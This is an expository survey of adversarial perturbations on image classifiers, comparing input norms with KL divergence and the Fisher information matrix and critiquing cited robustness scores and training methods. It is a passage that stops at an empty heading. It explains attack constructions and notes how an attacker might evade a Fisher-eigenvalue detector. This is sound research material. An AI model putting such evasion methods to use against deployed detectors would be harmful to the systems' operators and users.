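# Measuring Adversarial Perturbations by the Change in a Network's Output Distribution

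## What input norms and output divergence each measure

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, meant to change the output much more than the input change seems to warrant. Typically, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph. A person still sees the same photograph, but an image classifier (a network that sorts images into classes such as "cat" or "truck") puts it in a different class. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) credits a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues with first demonstrating this in deep networks.

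*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives security as one reason to study adversarial perturbations, and mentions road signs that a self-driving car misreads and malicious files that a detector lets through. It adds that they are worth studying even without an attacker, because a deliberate search finds failures that random testing misses. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

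*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses a simple calculation to show why a faint pattern can matter. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its input values, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. This raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An image has thousands of values, so that sum can be large even though no single value changes much.

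Let x be the clean input and δ the perturbation, so the network receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ, while output divergence measures how far apart the network's outputs on x and x + δ are. The norm of δ is the same for every network, but the divergence depends on the network, since the same δ may leave one classifier's output unchanged and change another's prediction. Most of the literature uses the norm to set a budget, the largest perturbation an attack may use, and treats the change in output as the attack's effect.

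### Norms of the input

The L2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one entry. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L-infinity norm of 0.031. Changing only one value, by 1, makes both norms 1. The uniform change is larger in the L2 norm, but the single-value change is about 32 times as large in the L-infinity norm.

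Because the two norms disagree, the choice of norm determines which changes an attacker may make. Carlini and colleagues use an L-infinity limit of 8/255 in one example and an L2 limit of 1.5 in another. The uniform change meets only the L-infinity limit, and the single-value change meets only the L2 limit. For an input of d values, the L2 norm is always between 1 and √d times the L-infinity norm, and √d is about 55 for this image. The single-value change is at the lower end of that range and the uniform change is at the upper end.

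Different norms can also give conflicting measures of perturbation size in trained networks. Alemi and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a penalty that makes the network discard information about its input, then tried to perturb ten images of a zero so that the classifiers would label them as ones. As they raised the penalty, the successful perturbations grew in both L2 and L-infinity norm, but their L0 norm, the number of pixels changed, fell.

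These quantities all stand in for an ideal measure, which the same paper describes as how easily a human observer notices the change. It says norms are commonly used "in lieu of such a measure". Carlini and colleagues state the assumption behind this substitution, which is that a small enough change under the chosen metric does not alter the input's true class.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares the different ways early papers justified their norms. Szegedy and colleagues used L2 and judged by eye whether a perturbation was small enough. Goodfellow and colleagues chose L-infinity because pixels have limited precision. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so a change smaller than one step should preserve the class. This argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight steps. The 2015 paper uses L2 and judges the size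 of a perturbation against the average length of the smallest change that turns one training example into an example of the opposite class.

Zhao treats the norm and its limit as part of what a robustness claim means, and grants that neither L2 nor L-infinity models perception perfectly. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) shows two perturbations with equal L-infinity norms where the more visible one has the smaller L2 norm. In some fields the size of the perturbation doesn't matter. For example, a malicious program altered to evade a detector can differ from the original by any amount, as long as it still does its damage.

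### Divergence between outputs

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class. Call the distribution on the clean input p and the one on the perturbed input q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over the classes y. It is the expected log ratio of the two probabilities, with p supplying the weights. It equals zero when the distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

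The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001 on the clean image, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the perturbed one. The divergence is about 0.51 nats from clean to perturbed and about 3.01 nats from perturbed to clean. The difference arises because the probability of the unlikely class rose by a factor of 4,000, a log ratio of magnitude 8.3, which is weighted by 0.0001 in the first direction and by 0.4 in the second. The divergence is generally large when the second distribution gives very little probability to an outcome that is likely under the first.

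Papers compute the KL divergence in different directions. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) puts the clean distribution first, while the attack that *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) calls the best performing in its field puts the perturbed distribution first. Two reported divergences are comparable only if they use the same direction. One way to avoid this mismatch is to use the symmetric KL, which Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) define in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* as the average of the two directions. For the example above, it is 1.76.

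KL divergence also has no upper limit. If p is an even split between two classes and q gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 6.2 nats. It rises to 13.1 nats at one in a trillion and is infinite at zero. Kuzina and her co-authors measured large values when they attacked a variational autoencoder trained on photographs of faces. In this kind of network, an encoder maps an image to a probability distribution over an internal variable z, called the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from z. The attacked images scored 0.97 to 0.99 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 is the maximum, but the average symmetric KL between the encoder's distributions ranged from 270 to 803.

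Total variation always lies between 0 and 1, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit. It is half the sum of the absolute differences |p(y) − q(y)|, or equivalently the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q assign to any one event. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so it is a metric, which KL is not. Total variation is at most √(KL/2), a bound that *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) uses in a proof. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation, but not the reverse. In the even-split example, total variation stays at 0.5 while KL rises from 6.2 to 13.1, and all the extra divergence comes from making a very improbable class even less probable.

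### A label flip is a different event

A classifier's label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a network with two classes gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on the clean image, and a perturbation reverses them. The label changes, although the divergence is only about 0.0008 nats and the total variation is 0.02. When the confident network's probability for the leading class falls from 0.9999 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.51 nats, more than six hundred times as large, but the label stays the same.

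The two cases differ in the leading class's starting probability. When it starts at 0.9999, the label changes only once it drops below 0.5, by which point the divergence has passed 0.69 nats. A starting probability of 0.51 needs only a small drop to change the label. An attacker who wants to change labels will therefore look for inputs near a decision boundary, while one who wants divergence may never cross a boundary. *Virtual adversarial* perturbations, for example, maximise KL divergence to supply training examples that make the network's output vary more smoothly around each input. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library for attacks and defences, notes that the method is not meant to produce misclassified inputs.

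### An attack as three choices

The 2022 paper by Kuzina and colleagues puts attacks of many kinds into one form. The attacker picks an output f of the network, a measure Δ of the difference between two outputs, and a norm with a budget ε. An untargeted attack moves the output as far as possible from where it was:

maximise Δ[ f(x + δ), f(x) ] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack chooses another input x′ and brings the output as close as possible to the output on that:

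minimise Δ[ f(x + δ), f(x′) ] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Kuzina and her co-authors call these unsupervised and supervised. Alemi and colleagues explain that targeted attacks usually need larger perturbations because the attacker has to reach one particular region rather than just cross the nearest boundary. The following table lists the attacks on variational autoencoders that the 2022 paper classifies this way.

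| Attack | Output compared | Measure of difference | Norm of δ | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space attack | Distribution over latent codes | KL divergence | L2 | Targeted |
| Unsupervised encoder attack | Distribution over latent codes | Symmetric KL | L2 | Untargeted |
| Targeted output attack | Rebuilt image | Squared Euclidean distance | L2 | Targeted |
| Maximum damage attack | Rebuilt image | Squared Euclidean distance | L2 | Untargeted |
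| Projected gradient descent attack | Distribution over latent codes | Wasserstein distance (the cost of moving one distribution's mass onto the other) | L-infinity | Untargeted |
| Adversarial accuracy | Class probabilities computed from the latent code | Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss | L-infinity | Untargeted |

The norm and the divergence can be chosen independently. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reuses the encoder attack with symmetric KL but limits δ by L-infinity, to 0.1 on small greyscale pictures of clothing and 0.05 on small colour photographs. The search uses projected gradient descent. At each step, the attacker computes how Δ changes with each input value, moves δ slightly in the direction that increases Δ, and returns it to the nearest permitted point if it has exceeded the budget. The paper repeats this 50 times for the clothing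 and 100 times for the photographs. The search can stop short of the true maximum, so the divergence it finds is a lower bound on the largest divergence the budget allows.

A budget can also be soft. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* gives two versions of the latent space attack, one with a hard limit on the L2 norm and one that minimises KL plus λ‖δ‖₂, where λ sets how heavily a larger perturbation is penalised. In the soft version, the search determines the size of δ, so a fair report of the attack has to state that size next to the divergence.

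### Why divergence cannot do without a limit on the input

Without the limit on δ, the targeted problem has a trivial solution. Setting δ = x′ − x turns the input into the target image, so the divergence is exactly zero. The untargeted problem is nearly as trivial, since replacing a cat with a truck changes the output greatly. Cornelius and colleagues make the same observation about attackers who may set pixels to any value, and Carlini and colleagues use it to test for bugs. An attack without limits must eventually succeed every time, if only by swapping in an image of another class, so an attack that doesn't is faulty.

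In these cases the network is working correctly, since its output changed because the content of the image changed. A large divergence indicates a defect only when the input change should not have affected the output, and we can't determine that from the divergence. We infer it from the norm, by assuming that small changes preserve the class.

Even a numerical limit has to be chosen carefully. According to Carlini and colleagues, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 is large enough to allow any image to be turned uniformly grey. They also say that people can often still read a handwritten digit under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most small colour photographs unrecognisable.

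One common definition of robustness fixes the perturbation budget and measures the worst loss an attacker can cause within it. The other fixes the effect, such as a wrong label, and measures the smallest perturbation that achieves it. Output divergence fits most naturally into the fixed-budget definition, where it replaces the loss.

The ordinary attack on a classifier uses the loss to lower the probability of the correct class, so the attacker must know that class. Using the divergence instead removes this requirement, because it compares the network's output on the perturbed input with its output on the original. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines its adversarial direction without labels, which allows training on image collections that are only partly labeled. The divergence also works where there are no classes, as with an encoder's distribution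 over latent codes. And it measures changes that don't flip the predicted class, such as the fall from 0.9999 to 0.6, on a continuous scale. For small δ, it grows roughly with the square of the step, at a rate that the Fisher information matrix describes.

Output divergence doesn't use labels, so its reference point is the network's output on the clean input, whether or not that output is correct. A perturbation that corrects a confident mistake therefore registers as a large divergence, just as a harmful one would.

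## Fisher information: how far the output moves for a small step

For a small perturbation δ, the output divergence is about ½δᵀG(x)δ, where G(x) is the Fisher information matrix at the input x. Statisticians usually compute Fisher information with respect to a model's parameters, to find how precisely data can determine them. Here the network's weights stay fixed and the input takes the place of the parameters, so G(x) has one row and one column for each input value.

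For an image classifier, G(x) is very far from a multiple of the identity matrix. If it were one, the divergence would be proportional to the squared L2 norm of the perturbation, and both measures would rank all small perturbations at x in the same order.

### Deriving the formula

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the network gives class y on input x. The divergence from the clean output to the perturbed one is

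KL = Σ p(y|x) [ ln p(y|x) − ln p(y|x + δ) ].

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, expand the last logarithm in powers of δ. Let g_y be the gradient of ln p(y|x) with respect to the input, and H_y the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

ln p(y|x + δ) ≈ ln p(y|x) + g_yᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_yδ.

Putting this into the divergence cancels ln p(y|x) and leaves

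KL ≈ − δᵀ Σ p(y|x) g_y − ½ δᵀ [ Σ p(y|x) H_y ] δ.

The first-order term is zero. Since g_y = ∇ log p(y|x) = ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x), the product p(y|x) g_y equals ∇p(y|x). Summing over classes gives the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

For the second-order term, differentiating g_y once more gives H_y = ∇²p(y|x) / p(y|x) − g_y g_yᵀ. Multiply by p(y|x) and sum over the classes. The ∇²p(y|x) parts again add up to a derivative of 1, which is zero, and what remains is −Σ p(y|x) g_y g_yᵀ. Hence

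KL ≈ ½ δᵀG(x)δ, with G(x) = Σ p(y|x) g_y g_yᵀ.

So G(x) is the average outer product of the gradients, weighted by the network's own probabilities. The reverse KL has the same second-order term, so the order of the two distributions hardly matters for small steps.

The neglected terms are of third order in δ. Zhang and colleagues measured them for four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The errors ranged from 0.000027 to 0.0017. They divided each error by the largest eigenvalue of G(x), got ratios below 0.001, and concluded that the error can be ignored. But this ratio leaves out the length of δ, so the error should be compared with ½ δᵀG(x)δ instead. An error of 0.0017 is less than 2% of a divergence of 0.1 nats, but it is larger than a divergence of 0.001 nats.

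### The worst direction at a fixed length

G(x) is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it has perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. If δ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, then its squared length is c₁² + c₂² + …, and δᵀG(x)δ is λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …. An attacker with a fixed L2 length ε therefore gets the largest divergence, about ½λ₁ε², by pointing δ along the leading eigenvector v₁.

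Small steps in most directions barely change the output. With K classes, G(x) is a sum of K outer products, so its rank is at most K. Zhang and colleagues state this bound, but their derivation implies a tighter one. The weighted gradients p(y|x) g_y sum to zero, so each is a combination of the others and the rank is at most K − 1. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 3,072 values per image, at most nine perpendicular directions change the output to second order, and the remaining 3,063 have no effect at that order.

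A random perturbation is therefore a poor guide to the worst one. Averaged over random directions, δᵀG(x)δ equals ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues divided by 3,072. At most nine eigenvalues are non-zero, so by this measure the worst step moves the output at least 341 times as far as the average step of the same L2 norm.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they tried to estimate λ₁ without access to gradients. Their method nudges the input along random directions and records how the log-probabilities change. For the convolutional network ResNet18, it gave 0.0056 on a set of medical images and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. The gradient-based values were 5.95 and 0.73, about 1,060 and 230 times as large.

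Because of the low rank, the exact calculation also takes little compute. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, G(x) has about 22.7 billion entries, too many to store easily. Let A be the matrix with columns √p(y|x) g_y. Then G(x) = AAᵀ, and the K by K matrix AᵀA, which has only 100 entries when there are ten classes, has the same non-zero eigenvalues. If u is the leading eigenvector of AᵀA, Au points along the leading eigenvector of G(x).

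### Direction and saturation in a two-class example

Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B. Let the score of A exceed the score of B by z = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ + b, where b is a constant, and let the probability of A be p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Call the weights w = (3, 0.1). The gradient of ln p(A) is (1 − p)w and the gradient of ln p(B) is −pw. Inserting these into the definition gives

G(x) = p(1 − p) wwᵀ, so KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(w·δ)².

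The matrix has rank one, as it must with two classes. At p = 0.5, a step of length 0.1 along the first axis gives w·δ = 0.3 and a divergence of about ½ × 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.01125 nats. A step of the same length along the second axis gives w·δ = 0.01 and a divergence of about 0.0000125 nats. The first divergence is 900 times the second, which is the square of 3/0.1, although the two steps have equal L2 norms and equal L-infinity norms.

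A longer step can also produce a smaller divergence. A step of length 2 along the second axis is twenty times as long as the step of 0.1 along the first, but its divergence is about 0.005 nats, less than half that of the shorter step.

If we change b so that the same input starts at p = 0.999, the step of 0.1 along the first axis gives ½ × 0.000999 × 0.09, or about 0.000045 nats, 250 times less than at p = 0.5. The perturbation and the weights are the same, and only the factor p(1 − p) has changed, from 0.25 to about 0.001. The scores move as far as before, but the probabilities barely change, an effect called saturation.

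Norm and divergence disagree for two separate reasons. Perturbations of a single input can have the same norm but different divergences because they point in different directions. Saturation varies between inputs and between networks, so the same perturbation can produce very different divergences.

Saturation also limits the step size for which the formula is accurate. At p = 0.999, a step of length 2.30 along the first axis, in the direction that lowers z, makes the two classes equally likely. The formula gives 0.024 nats for this step, while the exact divergence is 0.685 nats, about 29 times as much. A tiny λ₁ means that the output changes little close to x, but it can still change sharply a moderate distance away.

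The same separation holds with more than two classes. Zhang and colleagues write the matrix as G(x) = JᵀBJ, where J contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input. B = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends only on the probabilities and determines how much a change in the scores affects the output distribution. When one class has nearly all the probability, every entry of B approaches zero and λ₁ falls with it, however steep the scores are.

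### Rescaling the scores

Many classifiers divide all their scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Changing T changes the divergence, but it never changes which class has the highest score. Every input therefore keeps its label, and the smallest perturbation that changes the label stays the same.

The next table takes the two-class example at an input where p = 0.9 and T = 1, and varies only the temperature.

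| Temperature T | Probability of class A | Largest eigenvalue λ₁ | Shortest L2 step that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.022 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.73 |

Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.1 reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of about three million, although an attacker still needs exactly the same step to change the label. Raising the temperature also reduces the eigenvalue, because the scores become flatter. An overconfident or underconfident network can therefore have a small λ₁ without being any harder to fool.

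Zhang and colleagues take high confidence, with its small λ₁, as a sign of a stable and robust region, and near-uniform probabilities as a sign of a vulnerable one. This is often reasonable within one network, since confident inputs tend to lie further from a decision boundary, but the table shows that it can fail when comparing different networks.

### The one-step spectral attack

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher et al., 2018) was an early paper to use the leading eigenvector as an attack. Its one-step spectral attack aims to maximise the KL divergence from the clean output to the perturbed one at a fixed L2 norm. The method replaces the divergence with the quadratic form, takes the leading eigenvector as the direction of the perturbation and scales it to that norm.

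The attack finds the eigenvector by power iteration. It starts from a random vector η of length one, multiplies it by G(x), rescales it to length one and repeats until η stops changing. Each multiplication stretches η most along the leading eigenvector, so the other components shrink relative to that one. The attack doesn't need to build G(x), because G(x)η equals Σ p(y|x)(g_yᵀη)g_y, which needs only the gradients. Virtual adversarial training finds its perturbations in much the same way.

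Even this was slow on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, so Zhao and colleagues sampled classes at random according to the network's probabilities, making about a fifth as many draws as there are classes. This reduced the time from 47.8 seconds to 3.2.

An eigenvector defines a line but not a direction along it, because η and −η give the same value of the quadratic form. In the two-class example at p = 0.999, moving 0.1 one way along the first axis lowers p to 0.9987, and moving 0.1 the other way raises it to 0.9993. The two steps produce nearly equal divergences, but only one moves towards a wrong label. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute the classification loss after the step and reverse η if the loss has not risen. This check requires the label, which is not needed to find the eigenvector.

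They compared the attack with the fast gradient method, which takes one step along the gradient of the loss. For each image, they searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that fooled the network. The networks were LeNet-5 on MNIST (handwritten digits), a shortened VGG on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Pixel values were between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Fast gradient: images fooled | Fast gradient: mean smallest norm | Spectral attack: images fooled | Spectral attack: mean smallest norm |
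|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.98% | 2.11 | 95.68% | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.21% | 1.11 | 97.85% | 1.06 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 0.48 | 100% | 0.47 |

The spectral attack, which maximises the divergence, changed labels on MNIST with perturbations about 15% shorter than an attack that follows the loss needed. On photographs the difference was smaller, at 5% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted λ₁ against the smallest fooling norm for 800 randomly chosen MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. As λ₁ grew exponentially, the smallest norm fell roughly linearly. An approximation that Zhang and colleagues derive for confident networks suggests why. Let m be the gap between the leading class's score and that of its main rival. Then λ₁ is about e^(−m)‖∇m‖². If the scores change at a steady rate, the distance to the decision boundary is r = m/‖∇m‖, and

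ln λ₁ ≈ 2 ln‖∇m‖ − r‖∇m‖.

Among images where a network's scores are about equally steep, ln λ₁ decreases linearly with r, as the plot shows. This is due to saturation, since the network is sure of images far from the boundary and their eigenvalues are therefore small. A network with steeper or flatter scores would follow a different line, so the plot does not justify comparing eigenvalues between networks.

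Zhao and colleagues also use this effect to detect attacks with G(x). A perturbation just large enough to change the label usually leaves the image near a boundary, where the network is less sure and λ₁ is larger. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the top 20 eigenvalues to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones. They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random harmless one. The random forest's AUC against the spectral attack was 93.1% on MNIST and 98.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0% and 93.5% for a detector built from two earlier features. Its AUC against the fast gradient method was 96.1% on MNIST but 80.2% on CIFAR-10.

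Both datasets have ten classes, so G(x) has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, and at least eleven of the 20 features should be zero apart from rounding error. A more serious weakness is that none of the tested attacks was designed to avoid detection. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner, who defeated other detectors by modifying the attack objective. The two-class formula suggests that an attacker could evade this detector by continuing past the boundary until the network is confident in the wrong class. p(1 − p) would then be small again, and the eigenvalue would look like that of a clean image.

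### Following the curve

The spectral attack computes one direction at x and follows it in a straight line. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, argue that this direction is right only at the start, because G(x) and its leading eigenvector change from point to point. If we measure each tiny step by δᵀG(x)δ, the shortest path between two inputs is a curve, called a geodesic. A straight step starts in the same direction as the geodesic and then departs from it, most of all where the curvature is high.

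This makes no difference in the two-class example, because w is the same everywhere and the eigenvector therefore always has the same direction. In a deep network, however, the gradients of the scores change with the input.

Tron and colleagues define the ideal attack as finding the point farthest from x in geodesic distance within an L2 budget ε. Finding the exact curve would mean solving a differential equation for every candidate, which they rule out as too much computation. Their attack instead takes two steps. It first uses part of the budget to move along the leading eigenvector at x, arriving at x + v. It then chooses a second step w using the matrix at x + v, keeping the total displacement v + w within ε. They also derive a version that estimates the second matrix from the curvature at x.

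They choose between the two directions along the eigenvector much as Zhao and colleagues do, by taking the one that lowers the probability of the original class more. They report that on MNIST the two-step attack beat the one-step attack at every budget they tried. The final step had the same L2 size in both attacks, so the improvement came entirely from a better choice of direction. This is evidence that the matrix at x does not fully describe what happens within an ordinary attack budget.

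### The largest eigenvalue as a robustness score

Zhang and colleagues propose using λ₁ to compare whole networks without running any attack. Their main score is the average of λ₁ over a set of images, where lower means more robust. They also report the average of 1/λ₁, where higher means more robust.

They tested the scores against the success rates of two attacks, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. One was projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The other was the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), also with 20 steps, which searches for a small L2 perturbation that changes the label and has no 8/255 limit. They report a sample size of 500 images. All four networks in their CIFAR-10 comparison had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, and those images came from the CW attack.

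| Network | Average λ₁ | Average 1/λ₁ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The eigenvalues mostly match the attack results at the extremes. VGG16 has the lowest eigenvalue and resisted both attacks best, and DenseNet121 has the highest and did worst against CW. In the middle of the ranking, both attacks succeeded more often against ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, than against ResNet18, even though ViT-B-16 has the lower eigenvalue and should be more robust.

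Zhang and colleagues disregard the PGD column because the networks were trained on a different attack. They do not explain the CW reversal, but they note that the reciprocal score matches the CW order exactly.

Chance may account for part of this reversal. Both of ViT-B-16's success rates match multiples of 1/33 to two decimals, and both of ResNet18's match multiples of 1/74. This would fit a sample of about 100 images rather than 500, of which ViT-B-16 classified 33 correctly and ResNet18 classified 74 correctly. If so, CW fooled ViT-B-16 on 13 of 33 images and ResNet18 on 17 of 74, and a gap that large would arise by chance slightly less than 10% of the time.

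The difference between datasets is harder to attribute to chance. ResNet18 has an average λ₁ of 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on chest X-rays, so by that score it should be far more fragile on the X-rays. But CW succeeded on 95.24% of the ImageNet images and only 37.08% of the X-rays. The reciprocal score, 1.44 for ImageNet and 36.28 for the X-rays, is again consistent with the attack results, so the two versions of the score contradict each other on the same images.

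Saturation could produce exactly this. Suppose one network is nearly certain on nine images in ten, with λ₁ close to zero, and has steep scores and a λ₁ of 60 on the tenth. Its average λ₁ is about 6, but a limited attack may succeed only on the tenth image. A second network that is close to a boundary on every image, with a λ₁ of 1.1 each time, has a far lower average, yet the attack always succeeds. The average of λ₁ depends most on the few steepest, least certain images, while the average of 1/λ₁ depends most on the few most saturated ones. Both averages are high for the X-rays, so λ₁ varies widely across those images. Confidence may be the cause, but that is a guess, because the averages alone do not separate B from J.

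The temperature table suggests another possibility for ViT-B-16. If its scores were flatter than ResNet18's, it could have a lower eigenvalue without needing a larger perturbation to change its label. Rescaling both networks to the same average confidence and measuring λ₁ again would test this.

The 97,685.6 for VGG16 is easier to explain. Its average λ₁ is 0.09, whose reciprocal is only about 11, so some images must have extremely small eigenvalues to bring the average to nearly 100,000. A single image among the 500 with a λ₁ of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough. So would thirteen images like the one in the lowest-temperature row of the temperature table, which has a λ₁ of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ at an ordinary distance to the boundary. An average like this mostly measures how certain the network is on its easiest images.

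Zhang and colleagues come close to this explanation when they discuss MNIST, where ResNet18 has an average λ₁ of 0.01 and a reciprocal score of 24,510.91. They note that the network's output there is very certain, that this makes the eigenvalue tiny, and that the reciprocal has many outliers, but they treat this as a peculiarity of an easy dataset. VGG16 has a reciprocal score of 1.04 on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four architectures, in a table elsewhere in the paper that does not specify how the networks were trained. The same architecture thus ranks both last and first, with scores that differ by a factor of about 94,000.

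The score tracks attack success more closely when the architecture stays fixed. Adversarial training with CW lowered ResNet18's average λ₁ on CIFAR-10 from 2.38 to 0.82, a fall of 66%, and lowered the CW success rate by 68%. But PGD's success rate fell by only 13%, so the fall in λ₁ matched the fall in success rate only for the attack used in training.

In their limitations appendix, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that λ₁ depends on the data as well as the network, which makes a universal ranking difficult, and that the method so far handles only classification. They also note the computation needed for very large models and the lack of tests on the leading networks of RobustBench, a public robustness ranking. The appendix does not cover saturation or temperature. The researchers present the score as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks, and their results support that use. On CIFAR-100,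 computing the gradient-based score for ResNet18 took 267 seconds, compared with 83 for PGD.

### Training with the Fisher matrix

If a large λ₁ makes a network vulnerable, it seems natural to penalise it during training. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of this penalty. It replaces G(x) with the Fisher matrix taken with respect to the output probabilities rather than the input, which removes the network's gradients from the calculation. It then replaces the largest eigenvalue with the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is never smaller. The resulting penalty is Σ 1/pᵢ over the classes.

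This penalty is smallest when all classes are equally likely and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so it pushes the network away from certainty. Shen and colleagues argue that overconfident outputs are the sensitive ones, while Zhang and colleagues give the opposite interpretation.

In the two-class example, the penalty is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), while λ₁ is proportional to p(1 − p). With the slopes of the scores held fixed, reducing the penalty therefore raises λ₁, the eigenvalue the method is supposed to suppress. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.999 raises the penalty from 4 to about 1,001 but makes λ₁ about 250 times smaller. Shen and colleagues nevertheless report that attacks fooled their retrained networks less often, with no loss of accuracy, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The penalty may help by discouraging the network from inflating its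 scores, which is a different mechanism from suppressing λ₁.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the leading eigenvector for training in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*. They compute it for every training image through the small K by K matrix, perturb the image along it, and train on the perturbed and clean images together. They criticize ordinary adversarial training because many of its perturbations raise the loss without changing the predicted class.

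Their actual step differs from the theory in two ways. First, it uses only the sign of each coordinate of the eigenvector, adding or subtracting 8/255 at every input value. This is the exact worst case under an L-infinity limit with two classes, but not necessarily with more. Second, the algorithm doesn't check whether to step along the eigenvector or in the opposite direction, so some training images may move towards higher confidence in the correct class. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the loss.

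On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 trained this way kept 70.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, with an L2 limit of 0.5. Training on PGD examples gave 62.37%. Wei and colleagues also tested a simpler method that follows the gradient of loss plus KL divergence over several steps and needs no eigenvectors. It reached 70.15% under AutoAttack, so most of the gain over PGD training does not depend on the eigenvector. The simpler method did better than the eigenvector method against CW (60.33% to 55.25%) and under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

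Wei and colleagues attribute the weaker result on Tiny-ImageNet partly to noise in estimating G(x) with so many classes and partly to networks that had not fitted the data well. Every training method they tried lost accuracy on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which they connect with gradients that vary more from batch to batch.

Wei and colleagues also measured λ₁ after training. The median was 0.0287 for the eigenvector method and 0.1131 for the simpler one, about four times as high, although the two networks were almost equally accurate under AutoAttack. The median was 0.1438 for PGD training and 0.3011 for TRADES, an established method that trains on KL divergence. The TRADES network's median was about twice that of the PGD network, yet it was more accurate under AutoAttack (64.93% to 62.37%). Wei and colleagues take their own method's low median as a sign that training flattened the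 network's most sensitive direction, but greater confidence on the same images would also lower the median.

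## Output divergence as a robustness score, attack objective and training loss in classifiers

The eigenvalue λ₁ describes the output only in the immediate surroundings of an input, and most attack budgets reach further than that. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, propose a score that covers the whole budget. For an input x it is

ψ(x) = 1 / max KL( P(x) ‖ P(x + δ) ), with the maximum over all δ within the budget,

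where P(x) is a probability distribution computed from the network's class scores. If an attacker can move the output by at most 0.01 nats, the score is 100, and a higher score means a more robust network. The budget limits the L-infinity norm to 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues search for the maximum by gradient ascent on the divergence. If the search misses it, the score comes out too high.

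### Removing the effect of temperature

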